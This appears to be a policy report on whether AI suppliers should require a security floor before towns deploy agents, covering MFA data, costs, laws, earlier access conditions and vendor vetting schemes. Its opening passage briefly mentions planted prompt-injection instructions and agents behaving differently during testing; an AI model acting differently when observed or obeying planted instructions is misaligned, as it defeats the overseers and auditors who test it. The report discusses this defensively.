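An auditor can confirm that the agent's login doesn't open police files, but can't confirm that the model will resist the next planted instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider current evaluation methods so limited that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". They also warn that agents may behave differently during testing. A security floor should therefore consist mainly of limits outside the model, which an auditor can test directly and which still apply if the vendor changes the model.

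### Is it enough to ask whether a town has MFA?

A checklist question that asks only whether an institution has multi-factor authentication (MFA) is nearly useless, because Sophos found that 97% of the victims who blamed stolen credentials already had it in some form. The 503 victims in this group used an average of 2.5 kinds. About half used one-time passwords, about half used prompts in a phone app, and about half used passkeys, which replace the password with a key stored on a device.

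This doesn't show that MFA fails to protect people, because the survey has no comparison group of organisations that escaped attack. Sophos asked 5,000 organisations whether ransomware had hit them, but its report gives MFA figures only for the 503 victims. To measure the effect, we would need to know how common MFA is among similar organisations in general. If *v* is the share of victims with MFA and *p* is the share of all similar organisations with it, then

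*risk with MFA ÷ risk without MFA = (v ÷ p) ÷ ((1 − v) ÷ (1 − p))*

Sophos supplies *v* = 0.97, but *p* is unknown, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of all similar organisations with some MFA | Risk with MFA compared with risk without |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 times as high |
| 97% | The same |
| 99% | About a third as high |

Changing *p* by two percentage points is enough to move the estimate from MFA having no effect to MFA preventing two-thirds of these attacks. The first row wouldn't prove that MFA causes breaches, because organisations with more to steal may be more likely to use MFA and to attract criminals. The value of *v* is also uncertain, because only about 15 victims had no MFA.

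To explain the 97%, Sophos suggests that MFA may not have covered every system and that attackers may have found ways around it. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but Hamilton's unfinished MFA is a documented case of partial coverage.

It would be better to ask which logins still work with a password alone. Sophos found that 46% of the attacks that began with stolen credentials started at an application or system exposed to the internet, 27% on a user's device and 18% at the firewall, so those are the first places to look. The answer is a list of accounts, which an auditor can check against the systems themselves. Service accounts will remain on the list, so the auditor should also check where each one can log in.

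The same change improves other questions. A vendor could ask when staff last restored a file and how long it took, instead of asking whether the town has backups. It could also ask how many replies the agent drafted last Tuesday, rather than whether someone reviews the agent's logs. A town that doesn't test its backups or review its logs will find these questions harder to answer correctly by guessing.

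### What would it cost a small town?

The Center for Internet Security runs MS-ISAC and sells security services to public bodies. The prices it published in *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* allow a rough cost estimate for the example town, assuming 100 employees, 120 computers and servers, and an annual budget under $25 million.

| Service | Published price | Cost per year |
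|---|---|---|
| MS-ISAC membership | Up to $1,495 a year | $1,495 |
| Round-the-clock monitoring of computers | $54 to $72 each a year | $6,480 to $8,640 |
| Blocking of malicious web addresses | $210 a month for up to 150 users | $2,520 |
| Network sensor, optional | From $930 a month, or $1,130 with hardware | $11,160 to $13,560 |

The first three services cost between $10,500 and $12,700 a year, and adding the sensor roughly doubles that. None of them includes MFA, backups or any control specific to agents.

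Membership may cost the town nothing, depending on the state. By February 2026, 16 states and territories, including Texas and Vermont, had paid for statewide MS-ISAC membership or were completing the process, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). Statewide membership covers every eligible local body. Pennsylvania and seven other states had bought services for state agencies only, so a town there would have to pay for its own membership, although small bodies can apply for a free first year. Membership is the cheapest item in the table, so getting it free lowers the total by less than $1,500.

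A fuller set of protections would cost more. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS Critical Security Controls Implementation Group 1* contains 56 basic safeguards, which the Center calls an "emerging minimum standard" for all organisations. The Center's *The Cost of Cyber Defense* (2025) estimates that commercial tools for all 56 should take less than 20% of an organisation's IT budget. Stocchetti and Boell suggest estimating that budget at $5,000 a person, which would give the town a budget of $500,000 and mean the tools should cost less than $100,000. The town would probably spend much less, because it already owns some of the 16 types of tool involved and others have free versions.

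Staff time is harder to estimate, and none of these sources gives a figure in hours. The following numbers are assumptions:

| Task | Time | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's logs | 15 minutes each working day | 63 |
| Review accounts and permissions | 3 hours a month | 36 |
| Test a restore and practise stopping the agent | 6 hours a quarter | 24 |
| Install updates on time | 4 hours a week | 208 |

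The total is about 330 hours, nearly a tenth of two people's working time. At $50 an hour, it would cost $16,500, more than the three basic services. Setting up the 56 safeguards in the first year would take longer, about 450 hours at eight hours each. If the agent drafts 20 replies a day and the clerk spends two minutes checking each one, that adds about 170 hours of the clerk's time a year.

Excluding the clerk's time and the first-year setup, the services and staff work would cost about $28,000 a year. At the earlier estimates of $5,400 to $17,000 for each percentage point of ransomware risk, the floor would have to lower the town's yearly chance of an attack by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points to pay for itself. The assumed starting chance was 5%, so at $5,400 a point, preventing every attack would not quite cover the cost.

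Only part of this cost should be charged to the agent, because the monitoring, updates and account reviews also protect every other system in town hall. Reading the agent's logs, practising a shutdown and reviewing permissions take about 120 hours a year, or $6,000, and the town would have to do some of that even without an agent. That is a fairer figure than the full total to compare with the time the agent saves.

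American public bodies cite money more than any other problem. The Center for Internet Security reports that in the 2024 Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, 73% named insufficient funding as a concern and 33% named a shortage of security professionals. In Ireland, half of the 12 respondents cited a lack of skilled staff and only one cited budget or resources, but national departments are probably better funded than towns. Buying a monitoring service helps with both problems, though someone from the town still has to be available at any hour to answer its calls.

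A town that can't find $28,000 or 330 hours could still use a Level 1 agent. It would need MFA on the staff accounts, a vendor that installs its own updates, and a clerk who reads each draft before sending it.

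## What have rules and access conditions achieved so far?

No major AI supplier appears to make a customer's security a condition of ordinary access to its models, and few laws specify how a town must secure an agent. Card companies, the FBI, the British government and insurers have tried security conditions in other fields. Those conditions changed some of what organisations do, but there is much less evidence that they prevented breaches. Anthropic and OpenAI now set similar conditions for access to their strongest cybersecurity functions, but those conditions are too new to judge by results.

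### What binds a public body today

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of such a system must follow its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public authorities must also register their use of it. The logs and monitoring would help after a breach, but none of these duties concerns the institution's backups or old accounts. The Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems fall mainly on the company that makes the system.

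These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as the law firm Cooley explains. The amended law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally exempts systems already on the market when the main duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and Cooley lists their deadline as 2 August 2030. That deadline doesn't cover new systems, so a town that buys a newly launched high-risk system in 2028 can't wait until 2030.

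The example town's permit agent would probably not count as high-risk if the town were in Europe. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives tools that assess applications for public permits as an example of AI systems, other than high-risk ones, that can be biased. An agent that only checks for missing documents has less influence on the outcome than those tools.

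That would leave the town with a duty to train its staff, which the same amendment weakened. Deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it. An hour's talk on prompt injection might be enough to comply. Legislators thought the stricter duty burdened smaller organisations in particular.

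General security law covers some of the gap. The EU's NIS2 directive requires risk management and incident reporting from central government bodies and from regional bodies whose failure could cause serious disruption. Each member state decides whether to include local government, so similar towns in two member states may have different duties. European data protection law requires both towns to protect any personal data they handle with security suited to the risk.

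Britain has a similar data protection rule, under which its regulator reprimanded Hackney. Its main cybersecurity regulations, from 2018, cover operators of essential services such as water and energy but do not list councils as a category. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, would extend those regulations to data centres and larger IT service providers. As introduced, it would not cover councils, though it would cover some of the firms that run their systems.

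The United States has no general federal security law for towns, but some states have begun to pass their own. A 2025 Ohio law requires every local government to adopt a cybersecurity programme consistent with accepted practice, such as the Center for Internet Security's guidance, and to report incidents to the state's public safety department within seven days and to the state auditor within 30. A local government can pay a ransom only if its governing body passes a formal resolution explaining why the payment is in the public interest. Wood County's commissioners would have needed such a resolution to pay their $1.5 million ransom in 2024 if the law had been in force.

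Ohio's law largely lets each local government decide what its cybersecurity programme contains. It lists things a programme may include, such as ways to detect an attack and plans for repair, but requires no particular control. It also keeps the programme's records confidential. This denies attackers a guide to the town's weaknesses, but it also prevents residents from seeing whether the town is carrying out the programme. The state auditor is probably the only outsider who can find out.

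Florida passed a similar law in 2022. New York's 2025 law focuses on reporting and training, and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. None of these laws was written with AI agents in mind, but a programme that covers all of a town's IT should also cover any agent the town uses.

Contracts such as Tyler Technologies' add duties, with little checking of whether they are met. The Frontier Model Forum says developers, deployers and users share responsibility for security, but it only recommends isolation and narrow permissions. ITIF would instead start with minimum security standards for the technology that governments buy, which would bind vendors and spare towns some of the work.

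### Five earlier conditions

Outside AI, several organisations have made access to something valuable depend on security. The main ones that affect local governments work as follows:

| Condition | Who sets it | How it is checked | What can happen to those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, the payment card standard | A council founded by the major card companies | Outside assessors for the largest merchants, questionnaires for most small ones | Penalties passed on by the merchant's bank, and ultimately no card payments |
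| The FBI's security policy for criminal justice information | The FBI, advised by state and local agencies | Audits every three years | A correction plan, and ultimately no access to the records |
| The code of connection for Britain's Public Services Network | The UK government | A yearly application with the results of an outside security test | A correction plan, and ultimately disconnection |
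| Cyber Essentials | The UK government | A questionnaire that an outside body reviews, with hands-on tests for the "Plus" version | No certificate, which rules out some government contracts |
| MFA for cyber insurance | Each insurer | Usually an application form | A higher price, no policy or a refused claim |

A town that takes card payments for water bills has to meet PCI DSS, which has existed since 2004. The standard has changed how merchants work. For example, it forbids them to keep the three-digit security code after a payment, and many small merchants now send customers to a payment company's page so that card numbers never reach their own computers. This may be the most useful effect for a weak defender, because an attacker who breaks into the town's computers won't find card numbers stored there.

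Keeping up full compliance has proved harder. Verizon, which also assesses organisations against the card standard, found that about 55% of those it checked in 2016 still met every requirement at an interim review, falling to about 28% by 2019. These organisations paid for professional assessments, so small merchants who fill in their own questionnaires may do worse.

A certificate can also be out of date when an attack happens. Heartland Payment Systems, an American payment processor, had passed its assessment before attackers stole data on more than 100 million cards in 2008. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and restored it a few weeks later, after a new assessment. Visa said at the time that no breached company had been found to be compliant at the moment of its breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because investigators who search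 a breached network for a missed requirement will usually find one.

The FBI's policy has a narrower reach because it covers only the systems that handle information from the bureau's criminal records. Dallas could have met it in full and still had MFA on fewer than a third of its applications. The policy applies to anyone who handles that information, including a city's IT staff and outside contractors, and since October 2024 the bureau's auditors have been able to mark an agency down for lacking MFA. A police department can hardly work without those records, so the threat of losing them should motivate its chief to comply.

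No published study appears to compare breaches before and after the FBI introduced particular rules, or breaches at agencies that passed its audits with those at agencies that failed. An audit every three years can confirm that a department has the right policies and equipment, but it is less likely to catch lapses between audits, such as an account that somebody forgot to close.

### Threatening to cut off a council

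British councils used the Public Services Network to exchange data with central government, including the records they needed to pay housing benefit. To stay connected, a council had to meet its code of connection and renew its certificate each year. From 2013 the government enforced the code much more strictly, and councils that did not comply faced disconnection.

The rules had some effect. Councils spent money on separating their networks, replaced old software and stopped staff from reading work email on their own phones. Some complained that the rules were expensive and too rigid for a council with little sensitive data. The yearly outside test was a strength, because a tester can find weaknesses that the council doesn't know it has.

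But the threat was hard to carry out. If the government had disconnected a council, residents waiting for housing benefit would have suffered first. Both sides knew this, so a council with faults it couldn't fix quickly could expect a plan and a deadline instead of disconnection. That was probably the right outcome, but it made the code work more like supervised repair than a condition of access. In 2017 the government announced it would move away from the network because ordinary internet connections had become secure enough for most of this work.

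It is unclear how many breaches the code prevented, and there seems to be no official estimate. Councils had to join to get the data, so there was no obvious group of similar councils outside the scheme to compare them with.

### Do certified organisations suffer fewer attacks?

Cyber Essentials has the most striking numbers. The British government reports that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The certificate covers five basic areas: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and protection against malicious software. It requires organisations to install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days, about a third of the 43-day median in Verizon's data.

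The certificate probably explains only part of the difference. Organisations that apply for it may already have a careful IT manager and a board that cares about security, and those whose old servers can't meet the rules may never apply. This selection effect, a difference due to who applies, would exist even without the certificate.

The insurance figures don't show how many claims the certificate prevented, because that depends on how many the certified organisations would have made without it. Suppose 1,000 uncertified organisations make 25 claims a year and 1,000 certified ones make two, which is 92% fewer. If the certified organisations would otherwise have made 25 claims, the certificate prevented 23. If they were already careful and would have made only five, it prevented three of the five, or 60%. If they would have made two anyway, it prevented none.

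The true effect is probably above zero, because the five controls address the ways attackers usually get in. But a 92% reduction would be remarkable for a certificate whose basic version relies on the applicant's own answers.

A better test would compare organisations that had no choice about when to join. Florida's law makes this possible, because cities with at least 25,000 residents had to adopt security standards by January 2024 and smaller ones had until January 2025. A researcher could compare attacks during 2024 on cities just above and just below the line, which should otherwise be much alike. But with 40 cities in each group and a 5% yearly chance of an attack on each city, the expected count is only two attacks per group. If the law halved the risk, the expected difference would be one attack, which is far too small to distinguish from luck.

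Insurers have more data than any state, and a financial reason to study it. Most began requiring MFA around 2021, after ransomware claims rose sharply. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with the incidents they later suffered. Clients that used MFA for all remote access, administrator accounts and critical data were nearly 30% less likely to have a successful attack, and the reduction was much smaller for clients with partial coverage.

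In the same study, tightening the default settings on servers and other computers was associated with a reduction of more than 80%. Selection affects these numbers too, since a company that secures every server's settings probably does many other things well. Still, the comparison suggests that insurers may have settled on MFA partly because it is easy to ask about.

The insurance form is also easy to answer wrongly. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had declared that it used MFA for remote and administrator access but had used it only on its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. Hamilton, a public body, was similarly left without a payout when its claim was refused. A refusal may lead other customers to read the form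 more carefully, but it comes too late to help the customer that was attacked.

### Who may use the strongest cyber models?

AI suppliers have recently begun to set their own security conditions, for a different reason. Models that can find and exploit software flaws help both defenders and criminals, so Anthropic and OpenAI offer their least restricted versions only to applicants they have vetted. Both companies ask applicants what they want to do and set requirements for the applicants' own security. These requirements are stricter for more dangerous functions.

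Claude Mythos 5.2 is open to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone doing security work applies through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels. Defense Access is for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, and Specialized Access is for those who test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government.

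An organisation that wants Defense Access must verify its identity and describe its security work. It must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (MFA) and that it replaces its API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will need MFA that resists phishing and will no longer be able to use long-lived keys. Applicants for Red Team Access must also attest that they run background checks, use devices that the organisation controls and limit outgoing network connections. In-house testing teams must supply some proof that the organisation has a security programme. Either an independent audit report or the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report is enough.

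OpenAI decides on applications to its scheme, Daybreak, based on the applicant's identity, intended use and risk, among other things. Individuals can apply only for the lower level, Daybreak Blue, and must log in with a physical security key rather than a passkey stored in software. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* had reported.

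OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate process for organisations, with a business identity check followed by an internal review. Those approved for the higher level, Daybreak Red, must have staff log in through a single company-wide system. To use the most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, through a program, they must by default also list the network addresses their requests will come from. A thief who copied an organisation's access key would then also need to send requests from inside its network.

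| Scheme | What it asks about purpose | What it asks about the applicant's own security | How the supplier checks the security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | A description of the security work | MFA and keys that last no more than seven days | Attestation, and a technical block on older keys |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Evidence of authorised testing work | Stronger MFA, controlled devices, network limits, background checks | Attestation, some documents, and a technical block on keys |
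| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | The intended use | A physical security key | The account's own settings |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | A separate review for advanced work | A company-wide login, plus listed addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI verifies the setup for GPT-6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, biology research | A purpose that fits the institution's mission | Controls on insiders and a named person in charge | Attestation |

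The last row comes from OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which also requires applicants to report any suspected misuse or compromise within 24 hours. Few towns could promise that, because most would struggle to detect either one.

The security conditions have tightened quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI still accepted software passkeys from individual members and let organisations attest that their login system resisted phishing (*Introducing Advanced Account Security*, 2026). In June, Anthropic extended an earlier version of Mythos to about 150 more organisations, including water and power companies, but each had to meet security requirements first (MLex, *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries*, 2026).

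These schemes mostly examine how well a customer guards its access to the model. That makes sense, because the suppliers are worried about criminals using a stolen key. But a town could meet every condition for Defense Access even if nobody had ever tested its backups and half the people in the building could open its permit database. Red Team Access comes closer to testing the whole organisation, but few towns would have any use for it.

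The schemes also don't cover ordinary agents. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available with stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The example town could run its permit agent on Fable with an administrator login, and nobody at Anthropic would ask about the town's security. The access conditions are based on what the model will do for its user and don't address the risk that an attacker could use the model to harm that user.

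By default, Anthropic's approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A vendor needs separate approval for each service it wants to offer customers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI forbids members to pass Daybreak on to customers, and refers firms that want to serve outsiders to a partner programme. A supplier can therefore control which firms use its model to serve customers, at least for a small and valuable part of its business.

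### What happens to those who fail?

An applicant that fails loses less than a British council would have lost. Anthropic lets refused applicants keep using its general models and apply again after seven days. An organisation that doesn't qualify for a higher level may still get a lower one. At OpenAI, members without the right security key go back to standard access. A refusal therefore doesn't shut down a permit office, so the supplier can be strict.

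Both companies can also withdraw access later. Under OpenAI's contract for organisations, giving false information on the application is a serious breach. Customers must report suspected theft of their credentials immediately, and must cover third parties' losses if someone uses those credentials in violation of the terms. Government bodies are exempt from covering these losses if the law forbids them from accepting such a clause. This exemption will matter to many American towns, since state law often limits what they can promise to pay. Losing access is probably the more serious penalty for them.

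Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it refused over security, how many members it removed, or how many accounts thieves took over before and after the stricter rules. Even the number of refusals would help, because if every applicant meets a condition, it may not be much of a test. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity and purpose checks won't prevent all misuse.

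Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen key works, an effect that doesn't depend on statistics. If an organisation replaces a key every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average, whereas a permanent key works until somebody notices the theft. A thief can still do a great deal in three days, and one who controls the machine may be able to copy the next key too, but an old key left in a forgotten file becomes useless.

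### Conditions that changed behaviour

Anthropic also enforces the seven-day rule differently from most of the older conditions, without having to trust a form or wait three years for an audit. A customer that reaches the model through Anthropic's Claude Console gets no special access until its settings comply. The limits on the number of users at the higher levels are enforced in a similar way. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose special access until the number of users is back within the limit.

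Conditions seem to work better when they specify exactly what must be done and where. A ban on keeping the security code after a payment leaves much less room for interpretation than a requirement to adopt a cybersecurity programme. A town under pressure could meet Ohio's law with a template that nobody looks at again. But specific rules go out of date, and they can force a council to spend money on phones when its real problem is an old server. A yearly test by an outsider, as in the British code, is a reasonable compromise because the tester can look for whatever is wrong that year.

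The enforcer must also be willing to use the penalty. Suppliers can withdraw an optional function far more easily than a government can cut off access to benefit records. Insurers are willing to refuse claims, but that penalty only affects a town after an attack, and a busy council may reasonably guess that it won't be attacked this year.

Money probably matters as much as any of this. The organisations in the AI schemes are mostly security teams, for which a stricter login is a small expense. A condition that these teams meet in an afternoon might take the example town's two IT staff several weeks, and penalties will not give them more time. The British councils that complied had budgets they could redirect.

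Suppliers can enforce only some protections automatically. A supplier can reject an expired key or an unfamiliar network address without involving town hall staff, but it would still need forms and auditors to check for human review and backups.

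## Should access to AI models depend on a security floor?

A supplier could refuse to let the example town run its permit agent until the town met a security floor. The case for such a rule has five premises:

1. Breaches at weak deployers harm people who did not accept the risk.
2. Weak deployers will not reach adequate security unaided.
3. Suppliers can impose a security condition and check that customers meet it.
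4. The condition would reduce breaches.
5. The gain would exceed the cost of excluding the towns that fail.

Fairly good evidence shows that breaches harm residents and that poorly defended towns struggle to improve without help. It is much less clear that requiring a security floor would reduce breaches, because a town refused access may turn to something riskier. Other policies might bring many of the same gains at a lower cost.

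### Will weak towns improve on their own?

The premise that a poorly defended town harms others holds best for its residents, who can't keep the town from holding their records. It is weaker for other institutions, since most of the recorded harm that spread across institutions started at shared providers. If residents are the main victims, their state legislature has a better claim than an AI company to set a security floor, because residents can vote for its members and it already has authority over towns.

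The *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* found that 63% of state security chiefs were "not very confident" that local governments and public universities could protect public data, up from 35% in 2022. These figures reflect opinion, and the survey question did not separate local governments from universities.

Better evidence comes from Tennessee, whose chief information officer reported the state's results to a House subcommittee in *State and Local Cybersecurity* (Darby, 2026). Many of Tennessee's local governments have no dedicated IT staff. The state helped them assess their defences through the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review and passed on nearly all of about $21 million in federal grants. Among 208 organisations that completed the review three years running, the average score for detecting attacks rose from 2.98 to 4.05 on the seven-point scale, and the average for protecting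 systems from 3.42 to 4.27.

Those are large gains, but both scores are still below the recommended 5. A floor of 5 would probably have excluded many of these organisations even after three years of help. The scores are self-reported, and new questions in 2025 may have lowered some of them. Darby also warned that many local governments could not keep up the paid services if the grants ended. As a state official asking Congress for money, Darby had a reason to say this, but subscriptions do lapse without funding.

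The Tennessee results support helping towns at least as much as they support making access conditional on security, because a condition gives a town no money or staff. A condition would work best on councils that could improve their security but have other priorities. ITIF reports that many departments treat security as an IT matter and put off spending on it. In a town like that, the threat of losing the permit agent would give the IT staff a strong argument at budget time, but a town without the money would just be refused access. Nobody appears to have measured how many poorly defended towns are in each position.

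### Could suppliers impose and check a floor?

Suppliers can turn customers away. Anthropic first offered its Mythos Preview model only to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies, to keep it from malicious hackers, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). Checking every town's security would take much more work. Colin Ahern, New York's director of security and intelligence, who testified alongside Darby, said more than 20,000 public bodies in that state alone are eligible for federal cybersecurity grants. If each check took an hour, checking them all once would take one supplier about ten full-time staff for a year.

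The supplier would also need a way to measure a town's security. The Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, which thousands of public bodies completed, might have been a starting point, but Ahern told the subcommittee that it had ended. It was also anonymous, so a supplier would have needed each town's permission to see its score.

A security condition checked at the time of sale would miss some agents, because the town would not buy them separately. State security chiefs complained to NASCIO and Deloitte that vendors switch on AI features in products that agencies already use. If a routine update added an agent to the town's permit software, the condition would apply only if the vendor treated the new feature as a new purchase.

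Even if the checks worked, they would let a private company overrule an elected council on how to run the town's permit office. Voters can't remove the company's managers, and the town might have nowhere to appeal. The company could also set requirements that suited its business, such as the use of security products sold by its partners. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes a related argument that restricted releases of powerful models could concentrate power in a few companies and federal agencies while doing little to repair weak infrastructure.

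One reply is that companies already make such decisions. Tyler Technologies forbids its customers from letting agents make payments, and insurers refuse to cover towns without multi-factor authentication. A second reply is that a refused town could go to another supplier, but this weakens the case for the floor, because a strict supplier would lose customers to a less strict one.

A better reply is to have a public body write the requirements and hear appeals, while suppliers only enforce them. This removes most of the democratic objection. But a government with the authority to do that could probably impose security duties on towns directly, as Ohio has done, and would need suppliers only for the requirements that software can enforce.

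States are asking suppliers for more access. In May 2026, 14 states led by New York wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, asking them to take more account of state and local needs, according to Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level* (2026). Ahern wants state security centres to get new defensive models at the same time as federal agencies, and calls the present arrangement "two-tiered". The request is about tools for defending networks, so it doesn't conflict with a security floor for permit agents, but it suggests that some state officials would be wary of new barriers.

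### What would a refused town do?

A town that is refused access could improve its security and apply again, or it could go without the agent. It could also get an agent some other way, in which case the security floor might make matters worse.

An employee could install OpenClaw on a town laptop and connect it to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. No vendor could then refuse the town access, fix the model or notice unusual use. The town would also lose a vendor's default protections.

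Staff might also use private accounts. Heaton cites a report by the security company Menlo in which 68% of employees used free AI tools through personal accounts and 57% entered sensitive data. The figures aren't specific to local government, and Menlo sells products that control such use. But NASCIO (2026) lists unapproved employee use among the obstacles states face in adopting generative AI. Such use can be hard to detect because an employee may only be visiting a website and typing into it, as a Palo Alto Networks executive points out in Route Fifty's *Generative AI’s state government use ticks up* (2025).

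The two substitutes carry different risks. A clerk who pastes permit files into a chatbot may expose applicants' data, but an ordinary chatbot can't alter the town's database. A home-made agent with an administrator login could expose the data and alter the database. Heaton also cites IBM's finding that incidents involving unapproved AI cost an average of $670,000 more than the average breach. Organisations that lose track of their software may have more expensive breaches anyway, so unapproved AI may not explain the whole difference.

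A simple test shows when refusal backfires. Let *a* be the number of percentage points that the vendor's agent adds to a weak town's yearly risk, *b* the number that a substitute adds, and *s* the share of refused towns that use the substitute. Refusal lowers the average risk only if

*s × b < a*

If the vendor's agent adds two points and a homemade one adds four, refusal makes things worse once more than half of the refused towns build their own. The share is probably well below half for agents that need a connection to a permit database, because few small towns have anyone who could set up that connection. It could easily be above half for chat tools, which a clerk can open in a browser.

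Towns that pass could become careless. A council with a new certificate might connect the agent to tax records or cancel a security review because it assumes that somebody has checked everything. Heartland was breached after passing an assessment, which shows that an old pass can be a poor guide to current security. A narrower certificate would reduce this danger. It could cover one permit agent with a fixed list of permissions until a set date, so that connecting the tax records would require a new check.

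### What would exclusion cost?

Requiring a security floor would deny agents to the places with the fewest staff. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security told Axios that in some small bodies, the person in charge of IT is also the school nurse, or is the town clerk's grandson. NASCIO sees agents as a way to work through backlogs as older employees retire. An agent that saves ten hours a week matters far more in an office with one clerk than in one with twelve. Residents of the smallest towns would keep waiting for permits while larger towns passed the check and used agents to process theirs faster.

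This is a serious objection, but an agent that eases a shortage of clerks adds to the work of scarce IT staff, because somebody has to review its permissions and read its logs. Similarly, Axios reports that some state and local bodies aren't rushing to get the strongest cybersecurity models because they lack the people to use them. A floor with levels would also deny much less than a single pass mark, because a town that fell short of that mark could still use a Level 1 agent.

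Whether a security floor does more good than harm depends mostly on how many towns improve their security to meet it. Suppose 100 weakly defended towns want permit agents. With its current security, each has a 5% chance of a breach per year without an agent and a 7% chance with one. The chance falls to 4% for a town that meets the floor and uses an agent, and rises to 9% for a town that builds its own agent.

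| Policy | Towns that meet the floor | Towns that give up | Towns that use a substitute | Expected breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Floor, with help to meet it | 50 | 40 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Floor, without help | 10 | 30 | 60 | 7.3 |

With help, the floor prevents 2.1 breaches a year. The 50 towns that improve need $28,000 each, or $1.4 million a year in total, whoever pays. If an agent saves $20,000 of staff time a year, the 40 towns that give up lose another $0.8 million, which brings the total to $2.2 million. Preventing 2.1 breaches saves the towns $3.6 million if each breach costs them $1.70 million, but only $1.1 million if each costs $540,000. On the lower estimate, the floor is worthwhile only if each breach also costs people outside the town government about $510,000. Without help, the floor adds breaches, so it can't be worthwhile however much a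 breach costs.

All these figures are assumptions, and the last row is deliberately pessimistic about substitutes. But the comparison suggests that funding the towns matters more than how strict the condition is. ITIF takes a similar view of ransom bans, recommending that states give small governments money for backups and better security before a ban takes effect.

### Is the town the wrong target?

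Responsibility for security may belong to the software vendor, who can fix a product once for every customer. A vendor that serves 500 towns could make read-only access the default for all of them, while a security requirement on the towns would require 500 overworked staffs to make the same change separately.

ITIF wants federal agencies to set minimum security requirements for all technology that governments buy with federal money. It also wants Congress to require vendors to disclose flaws promptly and accept enforceable security duties in their contracts. It favours these measures partly because small jurisdictions often lack the staff and budget to follow national security frameworks, and because compliance paperwork takes time away from defence. ITIF doesn't propose that a town should have to pass a security check before it can use AI.

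Vendors are a sensible place to start, but the proposal has gaps. A town that bought its agent entirely with local taxes would fall outside the federal requirements, although it would still benefit if the vendor sold everyone the same version. A product standard also wouldn't protect the rest of the town's network, and one written for permit software might not cover agents unless someone updated it.

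### Where the main bodies stand

None of the main bodies that have published advice on agents in government appears to support an access condition for ordinary use. The closest to doing so is probably the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The agencies recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks, starting with little access and widening it in stages, and evaluating agents regularly to decide when to expand or reduce their role. They address this advice to the organisations that build, sell and run agents, but don't ask suppliers to refuse anyone access.

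Suppliers put much of the responsibility on the customer. OpenAI says the organisation that deploys an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". It advises companies to set an "expansion gate", which means that before they give an agent more reach, they write down how it could fail or be misused and which actions need approval. Companies apply this check themselves, and OpenAI doesn't promise to stop a careless customer from expanding an agent's reach. The Frontier Model Forum observes that some users are more skilled and more tolerant of risk than others. It wants to give users the knowledge to manage agents safely and doesn't suggest excluding the less skilled.

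NASCIO, which represents state technology chiefs, recommends treating agents as "untrusted by default" and giving them autonomy gradually. In an article on the National League of Cities' website, Heaton recommends limiting what AI tools can access but also tells local governments not to avoid adopting them. Heaton works for CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI risks, so the article is not formal League policy. Neither the League nor the National Association of Counties appears to have taken a formal position on conditions for access to AI models.

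This lack of support isn't strong evidence against the idea. Suppliers want customers, and associations of governments are unlikely to ask for rules that exclude their members. The security agencies have less reason to avoid the subject, but they may have given only advice because they have no power over who can buy an AI model.

### Six policies for the example town

The main policies differ in who pays, who checks and what a failing town loses. Each could apply to the permit agent:

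| Policy | Who pays | Who checks | What happens if the town fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full condition of access | The town | The supplier, through its vendor or an auditor | It gets no agent |
| Permissions that widen as security is shown | The town, in stages | The vendor, partly through the product's own settings | It keeps a more limited agent |
| Safe defaults | The supplier and vendor, who may raise prices | The vendor tests its product; nobody checks the town | It has no test to fail |
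| Agent hosted by a state or regional body | State or regional taxpayers, perhaps with a fee | The host's security team | The host limits its connection and helps with repairs |
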